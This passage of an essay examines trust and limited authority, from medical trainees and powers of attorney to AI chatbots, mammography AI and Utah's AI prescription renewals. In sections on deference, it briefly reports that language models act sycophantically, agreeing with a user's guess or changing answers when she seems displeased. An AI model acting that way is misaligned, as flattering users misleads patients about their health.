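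Level 3 works only if the trainee calls for help when she needs it. This is why *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) gives humility a central place among the qualities that make a trainee trustworthy, alongside capability, integrity, reliability and agency (readiness to act without being told). Humility here means knowing one's limits and being willing to ask for help. Jones expects similar signalling from richly trustworthy people, but the trainee signals to her supervisor, and the patient may never hear of it.

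The scheme depends on supervisors' judgements, which vary a lot. Large studies of workplace assessment have consistently found that much of the variation in scores comes from differences between assessors, often more than from differences between trainees (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026, *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*). Kleijer and colleagues think some of this variation is legitimate, since experts notice different things, but some of it plainly isn't. In one experiment they cite, assessors who already had several credible sources of evidence about a trainee changed their scores after hearing an extra anecdote. Kleijer and colleagues recommend that teams make the important decisions, which should help as long as the members haven't all heard the same anecdote.

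Supervisors also pass people they have doubts about. At workshops and conferences in 2022 and 2023, ten Cate asked 329 clinical educators whether they had ever signed off a trainee without being fully confident that the trainee had met critical objectives. Many remembered doing so. The polls were informal and the educators had chosen to attend, but educators who attend such events probably care more about assessment than most.

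Hospitals can use EPAs to decide which privileges to grant doctors. In *Procedural sedation competencies*, a 2024 consensus statement, all 14 panel members strongly agreed that a doctor should receive the privilege to give sedation independently only after documented competence in every relevant EPA. If hospitals followed this advice, they would grant the privilege based on a record of the doctor's supervised work at that task.

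### Powers of attorney

The law sets similar limits on people with no professional training. In the law of agency, a *principal* authorises an *agent* to act for her in dealings with others. The agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead him to believe she wants.

A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person to act for another. A patient facing months of treatment could sign a limited power that allows her brother to sell her flat for at least $200,000 before the end of June. If he agrees to sell it for $150,000 to a buyer who has read the document, the sale generally doesn't bind her. She could instead sign a general power, which would let him run her accounts, pay her bills and sell her property as he thought best.

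Even a general power of attorney has limits. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law that many US states have adopted, an agent needs express permission to give away the principal's property or change who receives her life insurance. Acts like these are the easiest way for an agent to enrich himself, and she might never discover them. England and Wales have separate documents for money and for health, so a woman can trust her brother with her flat and her husband with her hospital care, and courts will uphold that division. Someone with authority over a patient's health can use it only when she can't decide for herself, and can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it.

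No document covers everything that might happen. In situations the document doesn't cover, the Uniform Act requires the agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise to act in her best interest. Following her expectations resembles Shemmer's test for trustworthy people, which depends on what the trustor would have wanted. The best-interest rule gives some guidance to an agent who doesn't know what the principal would have wanted.

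The law also protects outsiders who can't see the limits. Suppose the patient tells everyone for years that her brother manages her flats, then privately forbids him to order repairs costing more than $1,000. He orders a $5,000 roof from a builder who doesn't know about the limit. She will usually have to pay, because her conduct gave the builder good reason to think her brother could order it. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. She may be able to recover the money from her brother. A hospital would have much the same problem if it told only the surgeon what he wasn't allowed to do, because the nurses preparing the operation couldn't know he was exceeding his limits.

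### Why a cap can beat both full discretion and none

The economist Bengt Holmström, beginning with his 1977 doctoral thesis, showed that a principal can often do better by letting an expert choose within limits than by leaving the decision entirely to him or deciding without him.

In a simple version of his problem, a public insurer wants every patient to get the right amount of treatment. The right amount for a particular patient is θ, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the doctor can see it. If the patient gets an amount *a*, the insurer's loss is (a − θ)², so large errors count much more heavily than small ones. The doctor prefers to give a little more, θ + b, perhaps because he is paid for each treatment, and his loss is (a − θ − b)². The insurer can't pay him for accuracy, but it can decide in advance which amounts he may choose.

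Suppose b is 0.3. An insurer that decides alone should give every patient 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the doctor full discretion, every patient gets 0.3 too much and the loss is 0.3², or 0.09. The insurer would therefore do slightly better by deciding alone, even though the doctor knows exactly what each patient needs.

Now suppose the insurer sets a cap, *c*. The doctor chooses θ + b when that is below the cap, and otherwise chooses the cap. The average loss is

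b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] ÷ 3

The first term comes from patients for whom the doctor gets the amount he wants, and the rest from patients for whom the cap stops him. As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With this cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3. For b = 0.3, the best cap is 0.7 and the loss is 0.054, well below both alternatives. Later work showed that under these assumptions no other set of permitted amounts does better.

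The cap works because it affects only the 60% of patients for whom the doctor would choose more than 0.7. These patients need between 0.4 and 1, or 0.7 on average, so the cap gives them the insurer's own best guess of what they need. The other 40%, who need less than 0.4, still get 0.3 too much, but the insurer accepts this because their treatment at least varies with their needs.

| Doctor's bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss if insurer decides alone |
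|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A cap makes little difference when the doctor's bias is small, because he can be given almost full discretion. With a bias of 0.5, he hits the cap with every patient, so his knowledge is useless to the insurer. The cap helps most between these cases, when he is too biased for full discretion but still worth consulting. This gives some precision to Stewart's warning that a domain of trust can be too narrow or too wide.

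The insurer also only has to check what the doctor did, which is much easier than finding out what the patient really needed.

The best cap leaves no patient further from the right amount than full discretion would. A patient who needs the full 1.0 gets 0.7, which is 0.3 too little, but under full discretion she would have got 0.3 too much. These errors are equally bad in the model, but often not in medicine. If too little treatment could kill the patient, the insurer should set a higher cap or none.

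The model also assumes that the doctor never misreads a patient. It therefore explains limits on experts whose interests differ from ours, while hospital privileges deal mainly with experts who may lack a skill. An unbiased doctor would need no cap in the model, but he would still need the hospital's permission to fit stents. The model's insurer must also know the size and direction of the doctor's bias, which real insurers can only estimate. The doctor can't ask for an exception, has no reputation to protect, and keeps the same motives under a cap. Baier would worry about that last assumption, because a conscientious doctor may become less conscientious once his employer treats him as someone who overtreats for money.

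### Trust in the institution

Patients who let a hospital set these limits have to trust it. Gin and colleagues argue that because patients can't oversee trainees or see their records, training institutions must make sure that patients' trust is justified.

Alfano and Huijts call trust that passes through someone else *vicarious*. A patient vicariously trusts a surgeon through a hospital if she trusts the hospital about surgery, the hospital trusts the surgeon about surgery, and she trusts the hospital to judge who can be trusted with surgery. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a hospital with kind nurses and clean wards can still be careless about which surgeons it allows to operate.

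The chain of trust can be longer when a doctor treats patients by video link. A federal rule, *42 CFR § 482.22* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), lets the patient's hospital rely on the privileging decisions of the distant hospital where the doctor works. The patient then depends on a hospital she may never have heard of, and Alfano and Huijts expect shorter chains to be more robust in general. The rule partly makes up for the added distance by requiring her own hospital to review the doctor's work and report any harmful events and complaints to the distant one.

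Hospitals are usually expected to show that they deserve trust by meeting targets, passing audits and publishing figures. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill argued that much of this accountability does harm. Officials tend to choose indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and professionals then work towards the indicators instead of serving patients well. She wanted "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain what they have done to people with enough time and experience to judge it.

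The Joint Commission's findings support her complaint about indicators. In 2025, its inspectors repeatedly found hospitals judging doctors in every specialty by general figures such as length of stay and completed records. These figures are very little help in judging whether an anaesthetist or a psychiatrist is good at the job. A hospital may limit a doctor to particular procedures, then renew that permission using evidence that has nothing to do with those procedures.

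O'Neill's remedy also has a weakness, since it depends on experienced people judging well. Kleijer and colleagues' evidence suggests that experienced people disagree a great deal, and the Joint Commission also criticised hospitals that relied on a department head's opinion without objective data. To judge a surgeon, I would want both figures specific to the operation and the opinions of colleagues who have watched her perform it.

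Alfano and Huijts argue that an institution can't win trust as friends do, by laughing together or going through hard times together, and that announcing its good intentions may backfire. They recommend giving the people affected a voice in decisions, answering the questions those people have, and having diverse staff, especially at the top. Much of their evidence comes from research on energy projects. In one set of studies on storing carbon dioxide underground, participants trusted the decision-makers more when industry and environmental groups both had a say than when neither did. Giving only one of them a say didn't raise trust, even when it was the environmental groups, whom people trusted more.

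They assume that the same methods should generally work for hospitals, which seems reasonable but needs testing. The studies also measured how much people trusted the decision-makers, and an institution could increase that trust without deserving it. Alfano and Huijts recognize this danger and describe residents near a new power line in the Netherlands who believed that officials had listened to them only to prevent unrest. If the residents were right, their distrust was sensible. Alfano and Huijts say that institutions should aim for as much trust as they deserve, not as much as they can get.

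Trusting an institution also changes whom people blame. According to *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), patients who trust an institution are less likely to get angry at its other members over one member's mistake, but they may come to blame the institution itself and trust it less over time. Blaming the institution is partly justified. If a hospital let someone without sedation privileges sedate a patient, the patient has a complaint against both the hospital and the person who gave the sedation.

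### Who checks the checkers

A hospital's doctors assess one another, and its governing body approves the results. The Joint Commission or a state agency inspects the hospital, CMS oversees the inspectors, and Congress oversees CMS. At each step, someone can ask why the people doing the checking deserve trust. There is reason to ask this about the Joint Commission, because hospitals pay it to accredit them.

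In January 2026 the Joint Commission cut its requirements for hospitals from 1,551 to 774. It says this will free staff to concentrate on patient care. It may well be right, because a shorter list is easier to follow and some of the old requirements were probably useless. But a patient can't judge for herself whether the cuts removed any real protection. She would need an expert on hospital regulation and a reason to trust that expert.

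O'Neill replies to this regress that elaborate safeguards must themselves rest on trust in the end. That is true, but safeguards can still protect patients even if nobody checks the inspectors. Suppose 1,000 doctors ask for privileges they shouldn't have, and hospitals refuse 900 of them. If inspectors then catch half of the remaining 100, patients face 50 unfit doctors instead of 1,000.

The calculation holds only if inspectors can see what the hospital missed. If they read only the file that the hospital prepared, they may catch none of the 100, and a third body reading the inspectors' report will do no better. Like the thousand followers of Goldman's guru, many checkers who rely on the same source may provide no more evidence than one. An inspector who watches an operation, or compares the operating list with the privilege list, adds more than another who approves the same file.

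The chain can also end in a check that needs no expert. Anyone can count how many patients died after an operation, though comparing surgeons fairly takes statisticians, who adjust for how ill the patients were. Patients can report that a doctor turned up drunk or that nobody answered the call button. These complaints won't show whether a surgeon chose the right artery, but they come from people outside the profession who have no reason to protect it.

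## Whether an AI system can be trusted or be an expert

The hospital that checks a patient's cardiologist doesn't check the chatbot on her phone. If she asks the chatbot why she is dizzy and says she trusts its answer, that is ordinary English, since people also say they trust Google Maps or a phone battery. Philosophers disagree about whether she can literally trust a chatbot, and about whether a system that answers far better than she could has the same kind of authority over her beliefs as her cardiologist. These questions are separate, because she has good reason to believe a thermometer's reading even if she can't trust the thermometer in Baier's sense.

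### The case that trust in AI is a category mistake

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the usual argument for this view:

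1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the trustor, or keeps its moral obligations to them.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems can't be trustworthy.

On this argument, an AI system such as a chatbot is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as the number seven is neither red nor green. This makes it different from a confidence trickster, who is untrustworthy.

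Zanotti and colleagues accept the second premise for current systems and leave open whether future ones might have intentions, consciousness and free will. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which Andrea Ferrario and colleagues reject. They say a person has "simple trust" in a system when relying on it without seeking further information about what it can do. For example, a doctor might check a diagnostic program against her own judgement for months and then stop checking. On this account, she trusts it from then on. Simple trust resembles Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, which people can also take towards an object such as a rope.

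Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, doubts that distinguishing two kinds of trust can reconcile the competing accounts, because they give opposite verdicts on the same cases. If Kant's neighbours stopped checking whether he was on time, then on Ferrario's account they trusted him, but on Baier's they merely relied on him. *Caveat Usor* instead treats trust as a cluster of attitudes, only some of which need a trustee with feelings or moral standing. It adds that users should never trust an AI system blindly, but should be ready to suspend their trust when signs of malfunction appear, without actively searching for them. This is good advice about a program that crashes or contradicts itself, but a fluent wrong answer may show no sign of malfunction.

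### The case for extending trust to AI

Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust would serve people best. He thinks either concept would do if everyone shared it and knew what they meant by it. But people use the word differently, and some philosophers want to reserve it for humans so that nobody imagines a machine has goodwill. Viehoff replies that they have overlooked a drawback of this narrow concept, because it also limits distrust. If the chatbot is not the sort of thing a patient can trust, she can't distrust it either.

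This loss seems fairly small. She can still call the chatbot unreliable and stop using it. She can no longer complain that the chatbot owed her something better, but she can make that complaint to the company that sold it.

Zanotti and colleagues start from the purpose of the phrase "trustworthy AI", using the example of programs that detect skin cancer. Many of these programs matched or beat doctors in testing, but some turned out to perform significantly worse on dark skin. Nobody could reconstruct how the programs reached a diagnosis, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a wrong one. Calling a program "reliable" doesn't cover all these concerns, so Zanotti and colleagues propose a separate notion of trust for AI. It has the same core as trust between people: a vulnerable trustor, a reliable trustee, and something more than reliability. For AI, the extra element consists of features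 such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

Part of their example concerns reliability. A program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, however accurate it is on average. The questions of transparency and responsibility support their view better. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of slides, objects that the proposal is too broad because not every ethical value matters for every system. It suggests asking whether an expert system is *credible*, meaning knowledgeable in its field and truthful. Their proposal also leaves out betrayal, which was Baier's reason for separating trust from reliance. A patient harmed by a fair and transparent program has no more reason to feel betrayed by it than by her blood-pressure monitor.

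### Trusting the people behind the system

Perhaps a doctor who uses a diagnostic program should trust people instead of the program. Philip Nickel's account, as Viehoff describes it, partly supports this. The doctor does trust the program if she gives it discretion and expects it to serve its purpose, but its designers are to blame if it fails.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees a difficulty in trusting AI the way we trust experts. Scientists rely on results they don't understand because they trust a colleague who does. No such colleague exists for a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from data in ways that even its builders often can't follow. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies with the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper argues that biologists can rely on it without anyone understanding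 everything it has learned, as long as they have convincing tests of its reliability for the purpose at hand and can trust the researchers who ran those tests to have done so properly.

The reply is persuasive, and it rightly places the trust in the people who test a system, since they have commitments and can break them, for example by hiding bad results. But trusting the testers supports relying on the system only for what they tested. A general chatbot also has more people behind it than AlphaFold2 does. One company may train the model, another may build it into an app, and a clinic may recommend the app to patients. If a patient gets bad advice, each can blame the others. Hawley's doubts about trusting groups also apply here.

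### What would change if the sceptics are right

Mark Ryan, whom Zanotti and colleagues quote, wants to replace the "trustworthy AI" paradigm with "reliable AI". The law would not have to change much, because legislators could impose all seven requirements in the *Guidelines* under a different title. These requirements include human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability.

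The sceptics' view matters more when something unforeseen happens. When you left your son with Mel, you counted on her friendship to guide her if the medicine ran short. If an AI system has neither goodwill nor commitments, a user can't rely on them to produce good conduct in a new situation. She has only evidence of how the system has behaved in similar ones. That evidence may be strong, since developers train their models to act on what users want and can test how often the models succeed. But it gets weaker the less the new situation resembles the tests. A user who accepts the sceptics' argument therefore has a reason to keep an AI system within tested limits more strictly than she would a conscientious doctor. Someone who thinks that trusting people is also only a matter of judging risk would see no difference between the two.

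### Artificial epistemic authorities

Reliance may be enough for an AI system to be an authority about what to believe. Rico Hauswald has argued that AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities", and Bell (2026) explains his argument in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Hauswald finds that people defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony. He therefore redefines an epistemic authority as something that provides indications of the truth strong enough that a person should believe what they indicate.

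Bell objects that this makes tree rings an authority on the age of the tree, and reduces authority to reliability. Zagzebski counts thermometers as authorities, so her supporters may not mind. But an authority in the fuller sense can also help someone reach the truth. A chatbot resembles a human adviser in that it answers questions, which tree rings and thermometers don't do.

Lange argues that since AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, we should give up definitions of authority that require beliefs and an intention to communicate. This argument moves too quickly from what people do to what they should do. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) describes students who ask AI whether they have understood a topic and what to study next. This gives the AI *de facto* authority over their learning, without the accountability of a human examiner, but it doesn't settle whether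 the students should believe what the AI tells them.

Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities at all, because they can't take responsibility or be accountable. "Bullshit" is the philosophers' term for talk produced without regard for the truth. Hauswald asks, in the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, why there shouldn't be *reliable* bullshit machines. Hauswald has a point, since a thermometer can be reliable without any regard for the truth. Accountability matters because a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, which gives patients some reason to believe her. Good test results could give people a different kind of reason to believe a language model. But the results would have to be very good, because they would have to replace both the doctor's record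 and her licence.

Bell thinks the redefinition doesn't help much with practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to believe. For these questions, he recommends treating an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, unless a relevant difference makes that inappropriate. Choosing between two systems would then mean using Goldman's evidence again, such as agreement, track record and bias. Bell doesn't think any of the main differences between humans and AI affect this case.

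One of them probably does. Bell mentions elsewhere that language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Suppose the patient writes "I think it's my new tablets, am I right?" to two chatbots, and both say yes. They may only be repeating her guess, in which case their agreement is worth as little as that of the guru's followers. Two cardiologists might flatter her too, but they are less likely to have learned to do so from the same kind of training.

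### Whether accuracy amounts to expertise

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, argues that accuracy does not make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, they argue, the two form a "hybrid" agent that can be both an expert and an authority. They conclude that discussions of trust in AI, and of any duty to believe it, should be about this hybrid. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, which summarises the paper, AI by itself can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

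A program that classifies heart scans may be right more often than any cardiologist, but it can't tell the patient whether the result would change if she lost weight, as an expert who understands the condition can. If she only wants to know what the scan shows, though, she seems to have little reason to believe the less accurate cardiologist just because he understands more. Pairing the program with a cardiologist doesn't always help either, because if he overrules a better program on a hunch, the pair is less accurate than the program alone.

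Language models complicate the matter because they do answer follow-up questions. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they still aren't the kind of thing that can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, because a generative system has no internal place to test, withdraw or defend a claim, even when its answers are accurate. This fits a chatbot that answers in one go from what it learned in training, but it fits less well with an AI agent that writes a program, runs it, finds an error and corrects it. One could reply that the agent's test happens outside the model, but a cardiologist who orders a blood test also relies on a test outside her own mind.

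In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic agent by what it does, so they don't need to settle whether it has justified beliefs. Such an agent pursues knowledge without sustained human input and changes what people know. They would base trust in it on demonstrated competence, on whether others can show its claims to be false, and on good intellectual conduct. Outsiders can check these, at least in principle, whereas there is no agreed test for understanding.

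### Instrument or expert

Whether AI is more like a microscope or a colleague affects what evidence a user should ask for. People trust an instrument because they know how it works and have calibrated it, and they trust an expert because of her training and standing among other experts. Duede, a philosopher of science, argues that deep learning has features of both, but that neither kind of reason is enough to justify believing it is reliable.

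Supporters of comparing AI to human experts point out that experts are opaque too. A patient believes her cardiologist even though she can't follow his reasoning. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, uses the comparison to guide the ethical use of opaque AI. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), listed on PhilPeople, Éloïse Boisseau disputes that this shared opacity entitles experts and AI to the same blind trust. A neural network may be opaque to everyone, while a cardiologist is much less opaque to other cardiologists, who can question him and spot a bad argument.

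Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant only to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They think AI may be the first thing to belong in both categories. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, likewise argues that people can properly trust a system nobody can explain if they have enough evidence of its past performance.

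One clear advantage of comparing AI to instruments is that instruments have known limits. Lack and colleagues consider a technology a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and can't do. A washing machine that predicts its running time meets this standard because its owner can check the prediction against a clock, but a chatbot that writes about any subject does not meet it so easily.

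### Lange's objections to AI pre-emption

Lange applies the debate about human experts to AI. *AI pre-emptionism* holds that when a system is an authority in some domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons. The view is appealing because a program doesn't get tired and may be far more accurate than the user. Lange adds that AI works free of social and economic pressures. This is true of the program, but the company that trains it does face those pressures.

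Lange then argues that AI strengthens three familiar objections to pre-emption. The first is uncritical deference. An authority can miss something the layperson knows, but a system's impressive record may lead users to assume it has already considered their reasons. The second is entrenchment, Lackey's worry about people trapped in corrupt communities. AI can shape what people see without their noticing, and Lange says it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. The third concerns the basis of a belief, since a doctor who drops her own diagnosis in favour of an unexplained output has nothing left to support what she believes.

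These objections are most convincing for programs that return only a verdict. Many chatbots now give reasons, and some decline questions they can't answer, so it is no longer true that AI never shows doubt. But the reasons may not reflect how the system reached its answer, and models vary widely in how often they guess, so a model's confident tone is still weak evidence that its answer is right.

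### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange proposes replacing pre-emption with a total evidence view, which treats the system's output as one weighty reason among the user's others. Lange's rule is that the user defers by default and holds back under the same four conditions as with a human expert: the question is outside the system's validated domain, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

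A user would struggle with the first condition. A program that reads skin images has a fairly definite validated domain, but that domain depends on more than the subject of the question. A patient with dark skin who asks whether her mole is cancerous is asking the question the program was built to answer, but she may still be outside its domain if its developers tested it mainly on light skin. She can't tell this by looking at the program. A general chatbot often has no list of validated domains, whereas a hospital keeps a list of each doctor's privileges. A good score on a set of health questions doesn't establish that the chatbot would answer hers reliably.

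One person can't easily collect evidence of bias or repeated errors. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for people like her. Even if she could check five of its answers, which she usually can't, there is about a one in three chance that all five would be right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An organisation that compares thousands of answers with later results could easily detect the problem.

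She can look for disagreement by asking another system, but she needs to know that it is comparably reliable, which is Goldman's problem again. She will also find more disagreement the more systems she asks. If each system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, two of them will disagree on 9.5% of questions, and a group of five will be split on about 23%. If the AI is much more reliable than her family doctor, the doctor's disagreement doesn't count under this condition. It could matter only if the doctor has noticed something the AI missed.

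That leaves the user's own information, which she is in the best position to check. She knows whether she told the chatbot about her sister's sleeping pills. Lange allows her to add the missing fact and ask again, which is usually better than weighing it herself. Sycophancy is a risk here too, since the chatbot may change its answer merely because she seems unhappy with it. She could reduce that risk by starting a new conversation and listing the pills among the other facts, without hinting at what she suspects.

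### Whether deferring by default is already pre-emption

If none of the conditions holds, Lange's user adopts the system's answer. Suppose she has told the chatbot when the dizziness began, and its answer takes the timing into account and rules out the tablets. The timing then no longer gives her a reason to withhold deference. She believes the answer, and her own reasons make no difference, as pre-emption recommends.

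Lange can reply that weighing the evidence would lead a layperson to the same answer as deferring. The arithmetic for human experts showed that she should always give the answer of a much more reliable expert, even if she also weighs her own opinion. But weighing would still affect how *confident* she should be in that answer, and Lange's rule covers only whether to defer.

Like Lange, some supporters of pre-emption allow exceptions. Constantin and Grundmann let people stop deferring when they have evidence against the authority's competence or honesty. The difference is in Lange's fourth condition, which lets a user hold back because of a reason that bears on the question itself, such as a mislabelled box of tablets. A strict pre-emptionist would have her set that reason aside. Lange's account is therefore closer to pre-emption with an exception for new information than its name suggests.

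This matters for two of the benefits Lange claims, one of which is that the account keeps professionals from losing their skills, since they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. But a radiologist who accepts the program's reading unless something looks wrong gets practice at noticing problems, not at reading scans, and she needs to read scans well to notice problems well. She would keep that skill better by writing down her own reading before she sees the program's, which would also make her a more independent check.

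The other benefit is an argument for human oversight based on accuracy alone, because somebody has to notice when a condition applies. This argument holds only as long as people overrule the system for good reasons more often than for bad ones. If the system improved so much that most human corrections were mistakes, accuracy would count against allowing them. Anyone who still wanted a human in charge would then need a different argument, such as Raz's point that making some decisions for oneself is more important than getting them right.

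Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when to stop deferring. Narrow medical imaging programs come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. For most questions put to a general chatbot, the first condition is enough to rule out deferring by default. The user may still treat the answer as a reason to believe something, but Lange doesn't explain how to judge the strength of that reason.

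## Medical AI: approved tools, general chatbots and limited licences

Lange thought narrow medical imaging programs came closest to being authorities. Breast screening is a good test of this, because a large trial has followed women whose scans such a program helped to read. People also rely on medical AI in two looser ways. Anyone can ask a general chatbot about their symptoms, and in Utah an AI may do one small part of a doctor's job. The three arrangements differ in who decides what the AI is for, who notices when a patient's case doesn't fit, and who answers for mistakes.

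### Reading mammograms in Sweden

In standard breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need two readers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

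The researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. The women were aged 40 to 74 and attended Sweden's national screening programme, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In one group, a commercial program scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. It also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

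The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate of interval cancers with AI was at most slightly higher than the rate without it. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without.

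AusDoc's headline of a 12% cut in interval cancers is too strong. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the rates work out to roughly 82 cases with the AI and 93 without it, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial shows that women were about as safe with the AI as without it, but it doesn't show that the AI prevented interval cancers.

The evidence for other benefits is better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. Standard reading caught 73.8% of cancers, according to epocrates. The other figures imply that AI-supported reading caught about 80%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, though, and only a longer study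 could show how many.

The trial tested the program with a radiologist looking at every scan, so the results don't show that the program could safely clear a woman by itself.

### What approval for an intended use permits

A company that sells medical software in the European Union has to state the software's *intended purpose* (*intended use* in the US). The statement covers what the software does, and usually which patients it is for and who should use it. Regulators or approved assessors judge the evidence for that use, and the company may market the software only for that use. If the software flags suspicious areas for a radiologist, the company would generally need a new assessment before selling it as a replacement for the radiologist, even if the code hadn't changed.

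Approval for a specific purpose restricts a device's seller more than the doctor. US law generally lets doctors use a lawfully sold device for other purposes, which is called off-label use. A hospital's list of privileges does restrict what a doctor may do there. A hospital that buys an approved program therefore still has to decide who may use it and for what.

A mammography program also has a narrow domain because it only takes in a mammogram and returns a score, so patients can't ask it about unrelated symptoms such as dizziness. It may still score a scan unlike those it was trained on, but in the Swedish trial the radiologist was there to notice. The radiologist and the screening programme also remain responsible for the reading, and the manufacturer can be liable if its product is faulty.

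### Asking a chatbot

General chatbots usually have no such statement of medical purpose, but people still ask them for medical advice. In July 2026, a spokesperson for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, is the largest study of the public using language models for medical decisions, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Doctors helped to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers gave these to 1,298 people, who had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an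 ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any other source they liked.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better on either question than people without one, who could use, for example, a standard internet search (Reuters, 2026).

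The models could evidently name the condition on their own, but accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower when members of the public used them. To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back (Nature Asia, 2026).

A good doctor prevents much of the first problem by asking questions. The patient with dizziness may not think to mention that it comes on when she stands up, but her cardiologist will ask. On Lange's view, the patient should not defer to the system when she has a reason it didn't consider, but the study suggests that she often won't know which facts about her case are such reasons.

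The participants acted out written scenarios. Real patients have more at stake and can describe how they feel, so they might do better or worse. The models also date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Better medical knowledge alone could add little to a score of 94.9%, but a newer model might ask better questions or give clearer advice about when to call an ambulance. The percentages for users are therefore not reliable estimates for current chatbots.

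A more durable finding from Bean and colleagues is that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the trouble real users had. A developer who wants to show that a chatbot helps patients has to test it with people, as the Swedish researchers tested their program with radiologists.

With a general chatbot, the user largely sets the domain by what she asks. The chatbot may decline to answer or tell her to see a doctor, but otherwise she has to notice that she needs a doctor. If the advice harms her, she may be able to sue the company, but no doctor has taken responsibility for her care.

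### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried something closer to a very small medical licence. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a video service staffed by doctors. The state would stop enforcing some licensing rules for twelve months so that Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. The renewal service opened in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A list of 192 drugs covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. For example, the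 AI could renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets, but she would have to see a doctor for stronger ones.

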